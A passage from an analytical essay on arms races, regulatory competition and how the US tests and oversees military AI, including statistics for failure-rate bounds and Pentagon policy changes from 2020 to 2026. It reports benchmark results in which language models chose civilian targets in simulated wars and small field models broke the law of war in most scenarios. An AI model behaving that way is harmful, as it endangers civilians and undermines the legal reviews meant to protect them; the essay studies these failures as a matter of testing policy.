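Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had listed as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. Her result is the most convincing of the three, though far less dramatic than Wallace's. About three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

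A correlation between arms races and war does not show that the weapons caused the wars. Two countries that claim the same province are likely to buy weapons and also likely to fight, and they might still fight if they had bought fewer. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. In 2011, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl asked whether arms races were just part of a rivalry that was dangerous anyway. Specialists still disagree about whether arms races cause war or are a symptom of hostility.

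Comparing rivals only with other rivals partly separates the effect of arms build-ups from that of rivalry itself. A recent dataset, still provisional, covers 2,324 confrontations between countries that already saw each other as strategic rivals. Of the 95 that followed a build-up on both sides, 21 percent became wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Rivalry alone therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, although more bitter rivalries may produce both more weapons and more wars.

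All these counts also include only disputes, so an arms race that frightened two countries into avoiding disputes altogether would not appear in the table. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, criticised earlier studies because this limitation meant they could not separate races that deter from races that escalate.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, used data on 161 countries over 75 years, including years of peace. They found no rise in the risk of conflict in the first few years after military spending went up, even though governments often spend more when they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Ten years after a 12 percent increase in spending, the risk of conflict was about 2 percent lower than average. That is roughly half a percentage point, since a typical country was in conflict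 in 26 percent of years.

Most of that fall was in civil wars, and in autocracies the risk rose slightly. The study also measured ordinary changes in one country's budget, not the simultaneous surge that Wallace had in mind, so it doesn't refute Sample. But it does weaken the argument that more military spending generally makes war more likely. When wars did happen, however, higher spending was associated with more deaths in battle.

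### When arming is the right choice

Even if an arms race makes war more likely, a country may be right to join it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) considers a build-up justified if it was the country's best way to protect itself in its situation, even if it led to war. He attributes the avoidable danger to "suboptimal" arming, when a country would have been safer with restraint or an arms control agreement.

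GW Research (2012), a George Washington University magazine, describes Glaser's view that whether a country should respond to a rival's build-up depends on how easy the country is to defend, as well as on the rival's strength. A state protected by an ocean, or by nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, can often choose not to respond, but a weak state with an open land border may not have that choice.

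Glaser's theory allows for rational arms races, but he judged that nearly all the states he examined had armed in ways that harmed their own security. The cases included Germany's navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal, according to Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for Austria's defence ministry. Pankratz found the reasoning coherent but doubted that contests between similar great powers offered much guidance for the present. Glaser was also judging these build-ups decades later, when mistakes are easier to recognise.

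A ministry that fields a drone after half the planned trials has lowered its testing standard, but the decision was a mistake only if the added risk outweighed the benefit of fielding the drone sooner.

### Competition over civilian rules

Research on civilian regulation is more relevant to safety because it measures standards directly. The worry is that governments will relax pollution or labour rules to attract or keep factories.

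American states are a good test of regulatory competition because they enforce many federal environmental laws themselves and compete for the same investment. Neal Woods (2006) studied how strictly they enforced rules on surface mining. States that were stricter than their competitors tended to relax enforcement, while laxer states did not tighten it, which is the pattern a race to the bottom should produce. David Konisky (2007) studied enforcement of the main federal pollution laws and found that states responded to their competitors by moving up as well as down. If states copy improvements as readily as cuts, competition makes their standards move together but does not necessarily lower them.

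Pollution rules may be a weak test of the theory because complying with them is a small part of most manufacturers' costs, so a factory has little reason to move to avoid them. Labour costs matter more. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found that when other countries' labour standards fell, a country's own tended to fall too. The connection was stronger for workplace practices than for labour laws. A comparable decline in weapons testing would be hard to see in official policy, because a ministry could keep its rules but grant more waivers, like those the V-22 programme's managers requested.

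Merchant shipping is probably the clearest civilian case of competition through low standards. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country it has no other connection to. That country earns fees and is also responsible for enforcing safety and labour rules aboard. If a tanker sinks, the oil usually reaches another country's coast. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

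European governments could not make Liberia inspect its ships better, but they could inspect foreign ships in their own ports. In 1982, fourteen maritime authorities agreed in Paris to do this and to detain dangerous ships until the owners repaired them. They later published lists ranking flags by their ships' records, and inspected ships with poor records more often. Owners who chose a lax flag now risked having their ships held in port for days. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest registries open to foreign owners, have since earned places on the list of good performers.

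Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) describes the overall result as a race to the middle. Large registries improved, but not all adopted the strictest rules, and owners of the worst ships could still look for a smaller registry with less to lose.

Competition can even raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep access to a large market. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere, and sometimes had reason to support them. German manufacturers, which already sold cleaner cars in America, had less to fear from tighter European rules than some of their competitors did.

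Vogel's effect depends on a large, rich market with strict rules, and it works better for rules about products than for rules about how factories make them. California can ban the sale of cars that pollute too much, but it has much less control over smoke from a foreign car plant.

Rival armed forces have no equivalent of the port inspector or the Californian market. The United States cannot detain a Chinese autonomous submarine until it passes a safety test, and China does not need American permission to use it. Allies have more leverage over each other, because a country that buys weapons from abroad can refuse those without good test results, and a coalition can keep an unreliable system out of a joint operation. These pressures could raise standards within an alliance but do little to raise a rival's.

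### The missing measurements

Studies of arms races measure spending and war, and studies of regulatory competition measure civilian rules and how strictly governments enforce them. No published study appears to test whether weapons become less reliable when the rivalry behind them intensifies. Richardson's arms race equations could be applied to skipped tests instead of weapons, with each country skipping more as its rival does. But the equations reach a stable level only if something restrains each country, which is the role of the fatigue term. Because skipping tests saves money, that restraint would have to come from accidents and failed missions, and nobody has estimated how strongly those restrain a defense ministry.

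A proper study would need to compare planned tests with completed ones across periods of stronger and weaker rivalry, and allow for the difficulty of each design. Some American data exist in the annual reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office has sent Congress since the 1980s, but China publishes nothing comparable.

Even with good access, a researcher could not simply count recorded defects. A fault that appears once in 100 uses has an 87 percent chance of showing up in 200 trials, but only an 18 percent chance in 20. A programme that cut its tests would therefore tend to record fewer defects, at least until its weapon had been in service long enough to fail.

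## How testing shows that a military AI system is reliable

An armed force can judge a test record with no failures only if it knows how many trials its testers ran and how closely those trials resembled the war its soldiers will fight.

### One recogniser, from requirement to use

An automatic target recogniser is software that finds and identifies military objects in images. Many work on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can capture the ground at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detecting possible targets in a large image and then classifying each one. Suppose an army wants a recogniser for its reconnaissance drones. The software must tell ten kinds of armoured vehicle apart and report them to an operator, who decides what to attack.

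The army has to start with a requirement that a system could fail to meet. For a system that recognises enemy tanks, a usable requirement specifies the vehicles, distances and weather, and the rates of missed tanks and false alarms that the army will accept. "Reliably recognises enemy tanks" is too vague, because almost any result could satisfy it. Without a specific requirement, officials end up deciding what is good enough after they have paid for the system, when they have most reason to accept it.

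Engineers then collect and label radar images of each vehicle. Gaps in this collection can do more harm than expected. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on images of 40 types of civilian vehicle seen from a shallow angle and tested it on images from an angle 45 degrees steeper. The network identified 22 percent of the test images correctly. Shaya then added steeper-angle training images for 30 of the types. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9 percent, and the network labelled about nine in ten of their images as one of the 30. An operator would see the software identify most vehicles fairly well and would have no sign that it was misnaming the rest.

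The developer's own tests are quick and cheap, and they catch ordinary mistakes, but a recogniser can pass them for the wrong reason. For more than 25 years researchers have measured radar recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99 percent. Shaya blacked out the centre of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. The network still named the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers have known about this weakness in MSTAR since 2004. A developer who skips such a check may deliver software that relies on the background instead of the vehicle.

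Developers can also fit a system too closely to a test they see often. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, testers therefore keep a separate set of data that the developers never see, including conditions unlike the training data. They also test whether the software's users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. These tests might show that the recogniser is accurate but too slow, or that tired operators misread its display, problems that soldiers would otherwise discover in combat.

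Lawyers also have to examine the system. States that have joined the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires a similar review. A lawyer cannot judge whether target-recognition software lets a commander tell tanks from buses unless someone has measured how often the software confuses them. Cutting the trials therefore weakens the legal review, even if the lawyers finish on time. Software that only advises an operator may not count as a weapon, in which case lawyers may never review it.

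A senior official then decides whether the evidence justifies fielding the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes two further reviews that US policy requires for autonomous weapons. Before formal development, a panel checks that the programme plans to test the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Before fielding, reviewers check that the tests were adequate and complete. The first review can force the programme to change the design while changes are still less expensive. Neither review achieves much if the reviewers cannot refuse approval, just as the officers on the launch pad at Tyuratam could not refuse.

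Operators need to know what the tests found. If the recogniser did badly in snow, drone crews should be told before winter, not just their headquarters.

After deploying a system, the army has to watch for changes in performance, because the enemy may buy new vehicles or move the fighting to a different landscape. Under the US manual, programme managers must set out in advance what would trigger new tests. Monitoring is hard in war because nobody checks the software's answers, and the army may never learn whether a vehicle it destroyed was a tank. Engineers can instead estimate accuracy from the software's own outputs, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that some common methods overestimate accuracy when conditions change.

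An update can also break something that used to work, so testers have to repeat old tests on each new version. Otherwise the army is relying on test results from software it no longer uses.

### Why AI is harder to test than an aircraft

Engineers can test an aircraft at some speeds and estimate its performance at the rest, because performance mostly changes smoothly and they know from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. Most machine learning has no equivalent theory, as the Department of Defense guidebook explains. A tiny change in an image can change the software's answer, and failures can occur anywhere between the tested points. Standard methods therefore tend to make such software look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance, by searching for failures and using each result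 to choose the next test.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard names for several ways that conditions in the field can also differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the images look different, perhaps because of snow or glare. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, as in the earlier example of tanks among civilian traffic. In a concept shift, the same image comes to mean something else, as when fighters start driving a civilian model of pickup truck into battle. Software that warns operators about unfamiliar images might help with snow, but it could miss the label and concept shifts in these examples, because each image would look familiar.

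Accuracy can fall sharply when a system is tested outside the scenes where it was trained. Shaya's network was right 97 percent of the time on fresh images from its training scenes and 23 percent of the time in other scenes. Testing only in the original scenes would not have revealed this drop. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the other scenes to 31 percent, so the surroundings had been misleading the network. Switching to a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. The 40 types that the network had to tell apart included many similar cars and trucks, so the drop might be smaller for ten kinds of armoured vehicle.

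An enemy deliberately looks for failures. Suppose a system for recognising tanks misses one in a thousand, and the ones it misses all have a certain pattern of netting over the turret. Once the enemy notices, it will put that netting on every tank. The US manual requires testers to try to deceive AI systems, but the testers have to guess what an enemy will think of.

Language models are even harder to test. A recogniser performs one task, while an officer may use the same language model to translate an intercepted message, draft a plan and check whether the plan is legal. Good results on one task are weak evidence about the others. ChatGPT's ability to write programs from a description, for instance, somewhat surprised its developers. Suppliers also replace their models often. The department left generative AI, which includes language models, out of its 2024 testing manual pending more mature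 procedures, and the 2025 guidebook describes testing such models as "still in its infancy".

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a recogniser fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can ask how large *p* could be before a perfect record became surprising. By convention, they draw the line where such a record would have a 5 percent chance:

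(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free trials is about 3/*n*. To show that a recogniser fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the army needs about 3,000 failure-free trials. After 20 such trials, it can rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent.

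If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1 in 630, and the army needs roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. Estimating a failure rate also takes many trials. For a rate of about 2 percent, an estimate accurate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,100 test cases, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). For such reasons, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties where a physical system needs few test conditions.

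Trials are often less independent than they look. If the software recognises a tank in one frame of a video, it will probably recognise it in the next, so 3,000 frames from 80 videos may amount to something closer to 80 independent trials. A perfect score would then give an upper bound on the error rate of about 4 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would give.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the recogniser passes 3,000 trials in dry summer weather, and the army then fights a war where one encounter in ten happens in snow. If the recogniser fails 20 percent of the time in snow, it will fail in at least 2 percent of all encounters, 20 times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly for summer conditions, but another 50,000 summer trials would not have revealed the failures in snow.

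If testers have at least some results from each condition, they can weight those results by how often the army expects to fight in that condition. Suppose they run 900 summer trials with 9 failures and 100 winter trials with 20. The overall failure rate is 2.9 percent. If the army expects 70 percent of its fighting to be in winter and the rest in summer, the better estimate is 0.3 × 1 percent plus 0.7 × 20 percent, or 14.3 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends this kind of reweighting. It cannot correct for a condition that nobody tested, and it relies on the army's forecast of the war. An enemy who learns that the system fails more often in winter may also choose to attack then.

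### What recent tests have found

Armed forces publish few test results for the target-recognition software they use, so most of the public evidence comes from systems that nobody has fielded. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of freely available detection software on 80 military videos from France and Norway. None of the software had been trained on military images. The study scored the software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and combines the share of objects the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

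The best score was 29.3 percent. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10 percent for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best model's aerial-view score from 18.7 to 25.8 percent but lowered its ground-view score from 29.7 to 21.9 percent.

These figures somewhat understate the software's performance, and they are not the share of tanks found. The software could lose credit for drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter to an operator. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. An army that rushed such software into service without that training would probably regret it, but the study provides little evidence about software that has had it.

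The results for language models are no more reassuring. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), models chose targets in a simulated conflict, and all of them targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on historical fighting. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models meant for field equipment broke it in nearly 70 percent of cases. Compressing models to fit smaller computers, or giving them incomplete information, also made them perform much worse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions drawn from US military law and ethics rules, and found wide differences between the models.

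Written scenarios differ greatly from work in a headquarters, where officers would check at least some of the output. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The finding about compression is likely to stay relevant for longer, because it means a test of the full model in a data centre is poor evidence about the smaller copy in a vehicle.

### Whether AI companies have weakened the meaning of "safety"

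Engineers who certify reactors and aircraft have to show that a system meets a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. They often present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using safety terms without their established meaning. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

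Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies often use "safety" to refer to whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities, with no specific use in mind. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when its purpose is to prove that a system meets a target someone else has set. "Red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, has the same weakness if nobody has defined what counts as harm in a given military task. Officials who recognise these terms may then approve a system that has never met the standards the terms imply. Khlaaf and Myers West expect competition with China to be used as an excuse for a race to the bottom, which they think would weaken US forces.

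The older standards are demanding. At the loosest level of one common scale, the safety integrity level, a safety function may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the strictest, no more than 0.01 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets these limits would take about 30 trials without a failure at the loosest level and 30,000 at the strictest. The lowest breach rate in *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, 16.7 percent, exceeds even the loosest limit, although it measures something different.

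The charge that company vocabulary has displaced conventional testing fits language models better than recognisers. For recognisers, the US manual and guidebook still require evidence of reliability under realistic conditions. The department had no mature procedure for testing generative AI, which makes it easier for a company's own tests to fill the gap. Khlaaf and Myers West note that the United States worked out its standards for nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union. This is good evidence against the view that rivalry makes strict standards impossible, but their main example is nuclear power, and the Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers for seven years after the accident at Goldsboro.

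Defenders of the companies' methods can answer that an analysis of one intended use would miss unexpected abilities, and that people will use a general model for tasks its developers never considered. The guidebook partly supports this answer, since it calls for testing which other tasks a model performs reliably. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful, but not that they can replace safety analysis. They also object that an attempt by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2025) to build proper safety cases for AI still lacks concrete limits on risk.

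One could also reply that these systems should be compared with people, who also misidentify targets. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. This is the least convincing part of their argument, since a commander who turns down the software still has to rely on people. But equal error rates would not make the two equally safe, because a software fault, unlike one analyst's fatigue, can cause the same mistake in every unit that uses the software.

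### Faster testing and less testing

Leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated cycles, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025). They involve testers early, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. GAO found some of these practices in the US rules for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the rules that govern most weapons spending. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Defense Department and the armed services accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the other one, which would have required formal agreements for continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

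For the army's recogniser, this would mean giving an early version to a drone crew within months, instead of holding one large trial after three years. The crew would find the problem with snow in the first winter, when engineers could still collect new images. The problems that appear in testing were there before the test, though officials often blame them for delays. Programmes also create delays by starting before their technology is ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a major weapon had risen to more than 12 years, and that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 had begun with immature technology.

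Simulation can supply trials that would be too rare, dangerous or expensive to run in reality. For example, engineers can generate radar images of a tank from angles that no aircraft has flown. But Shaya notes that real and simulated radar images still differ, and 3,000 simulated trials without a failure put a bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. Testers need enough real trials to check that simulated results match real ones.

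Some changes to the rules would allow more testing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test of an aircraft with nobody aboard puts fewer lives at risk. Armed services could also reuse each other's evidence. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approving software for a US military network routinely takes three to six months, although the target for new AI models is 30 days. Courtney also reports that a model certified by one service must start the process again in another. The paper proposes automated approval within 72 hours for office chatbots and similar tools, but would keep the full process for targeting systems.

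An army can test faster without weakening the evidence by running trials in parallel. If it flies ten drones instead of one, it can finish 3,000 trials in a tenth of the time and still claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it saves the same time by stopping after 300 trials, it can claim only a rate below 1 in 100. The finishing date would be the same in both cases, so outsiders have to ask for the number and variety of trials.

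When engineers change a system between rounds of testing, the total number of trials can overstate how thoroughly the final version has been tested. Suppose the army runs 3,000 trials of a recogniser without a failure, but engineers improve it after every 300, producing ten versions. Only the last 300 trials tested the version that soldiers will receive. The earlier trials still provide some evidence if the changes were small, but the army has to show that they were, or repeat enough of the old tests on the final version to replace the missing evidence.

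## How governments have changed their own safeguards

Officials can drop a test more easily when only their own policy requires it than when a law does. US law requires operational testing before a major weapons programme enters full production. But most US rules specific to military AI are memos, manuals and directives, which the Department of Defense can change or waive by itself. From 2020 to 2024 the government mostly added to these rules. Since 2025 it has cut the staff who oversee testing and told officials to remove whatever slows deployment.

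### American rules before 2025

In February 2020, under President Donald Trump, the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. The reliability principle calls for systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. Under President Joe Biden, a May 2021 memo set out six "Responsible AI" tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks, such as developing tools for applying the principles at each stage of a project. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the plan treated safety as a way to speed up adoption, because people hesitate less to adopt a system they trust.

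The tenets were weak as rules because the department had not issued them as a formal instruction, though it had signalled that its staff should follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, called them "a memo, right, at the end of the day" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who developed the adoption-capacity theory, ran the Pentagon office presenting the revision at the time. He told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary can waive the directive's two reviews of autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent. Weapons must also allow "appropriate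 levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the department applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the reviews. The department could therefore apply the directive more or less strictly without changing the text.

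Biden added further safeguards in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. The accompanying guidance barred the armed forces and intelligence agencies from some uses of AI, and required risk assessments and tests for other uses with serious consequences.

### Cuts to the testing office

In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year, and said it would remove duplicated work and get weapons to the forces sooner.

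The armed services run most operational tests themselves. The central office approves the test plans for important programmes, watches the trials, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Halving its staff therefore cancels few trials directly, but it leaves fewer people to notice when a service has planned too few trials or left out the hard ones. Such a check might have caught the missing tests in the V-22 programme, or at least made its managers justify the omission to someone outside the programme.

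Liang reports that the department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office further, reducing its funding by two-thirds. No one has published a count of the tests that programmes have dropped since the 2025 order, so the order's effect on reliability is still unknown.

### How the January 2026 strategy works

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future (Department of War, 2026). The strategy starts seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks, another develops new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a third gives three million military and civilian staff access to language models. Each project has a single leader and had to hold a first demonstration within six months.

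A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Under the strategy, officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, data sharing, hiring, contracting and permission to run software on military networks. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. On a literal reading, it could waive much of the department's testing manual for AI, and perhaps the reviews under Directive 3000.09, though the strategy does not mention the directive.

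The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who since August 2025 has also supervised the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office is responsible for both accelerating AI and overseeing Responsible AI. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, keeps such jobs in separate offices. The department does not appear to have published a list of what the board has waived, and the board may have used its power mainly to waive paperwork.

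The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange deliveries so that the armed forces can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model for ten tasks, and its testers can check 100 answers a day, or 300 per task in 30 days. If they find no mistakes, they can claim an error rate below about 1 in 100, which might be good enough for summarising reports but not for checking whether a building is a hospital. To claim less than 1 in 1,000 for every task, they would need 300 days, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. The department could gather this stronger evidence within the 30-day deadline if it paid for ten times as many testers.

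Every month the AI office must report how quickly the projects deploy their systems. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The strategy requires no measure of how often a system fails. The measures it does require would reveal a drone that crashes or a chatbot that nobody uses, but software that recommends the wrong targets could score well for a long time if operators used it every day and nobody investigated the strikes.

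The strategy justifies all this on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what people intend. The strategy does not define the word or estimate either risk. Its argument is reasonable for an AI office assistant whose mistakes staff can easily correct, but much harder to accept for a weapon that might fire on an airliner. The strategy gives no rule for deciding which systems are too dangerous to treat this way.

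Hegseth wants officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war". Officials who do so in peacetime will accept the rate of failure they would accept in a war, without the emergency that could justify it.

### The June memorandum and Directive 3000.09

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance attached to it. It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it covers reliability more fully than the January strategy did. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. On paper, this is more demanding than the 2020 principle, which concerned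 testing within defined uses.

The memorandum also orders practical work on testing. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A separate plan for computing facilities should include a test range, if Congress funds it. Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change a system without federal knowledge and approval. This clause mainly concerns the government's dispute with suppliers, but it also helps testers, because an update they do not know about would make their results out of date.

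The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 revision is the latest known text. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

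In a June letter to the department, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also warned that an ally might stop US forces from using its bases or airspace after an accident, and that an enemy could try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. In that case, the United States could lose more military access by rushing a weapon than by delaying it.

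Some specialists want to change what the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This could bring decision-support software closer to being covered by the rules for weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller update to the definitions. Changing the definitions could matter as much as changing the reviews, because a programme outside the definition needs no waiver.

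### What GAO found inside the department

GAO's October 2026 review examined whether the department had carried out its own Responsible AI plan. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026, four years after the department set them. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department has also been slow to identify its AI workers. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timetable for doing so, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

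A Pentagon council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said that working together could have helped solve problems they had during those months. The council has since resumed meeting, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO thought it could lapse again because it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

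The January strategy cannot have caused this lapse, which began more than a year earlier, under President Biden. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so at least some of the time taken from this safety work went to other safety work.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Some projects recognised targets automatically, and others processed surveillance or supported tactical decisions.

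| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set one up or begun to |

The four teams that had identified no risks may have had harmless software, or may not have looked for risks, so the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the more worrying ones. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse, although Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

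The survey is useful mainly as a baseline. It ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy took effect, and its ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had counted by February 2026. If GAO repeated the survey in 2027, the results could show whether the push for speed had made oversight worse. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

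### The case for removing barriers

Many of the old barriers did little for safety. One was that different armed services each had to approve the same model. The January strategy tries to end this repetition by making the services accept each other's approvals more quickly. Even critics of the strategy, such as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the barriers the department removed as long overdue for removal.

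Delay can also kill people. Suppose ten drones attack a base every month, and its existing defences stop five of them. A new AI system would stop eight, and six months of further testing and repairs would raise that to nine. If the base waits for the better version, 30 drones get through during those six months instead of 12. The better version then stops only one more drone a month than the early one, so it takes another 18 months to make up for the 18 extra drones that got through. In this case the base should use the early version and improve it while it is running.

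The calculation changes if the early version sometimes fires at friendly helicopters, and accounting for that danger requires tests to estimate how often it happens. If nobody is attacking the base, delay causes no deaths. The argument that delay causes deaths is therefore strong for defensive systems in a war, but weak for offensive systems in peacetime unless a war is likely soon.

Kane and Chaudhry's main criticism is that the department removed obstacles to using AI without building enough capacity to evaluate it. On 1 May 2026, for example, it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities, staff or legal advice. Kane and Chaudhry also think that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because soldiers will bypass a model if nobody has found out where it fails. Because they also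 worry about automation bias, they expect some users to trust the models too little and others too much. Both are plausible, since users who do not know where a model fails cannot judge well when to rely on it.

Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite an April 2025 test in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, but suppliers have since replaced those models. They also say that the June memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month. In the public text, the only deadline is that models should reach staff "without delay", and the 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

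The complaint that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance is partly right. The memorandum specifies who must write the testing methods, but it does not give anyone clear power to stop a system that fails the tests or direct new money to the work.

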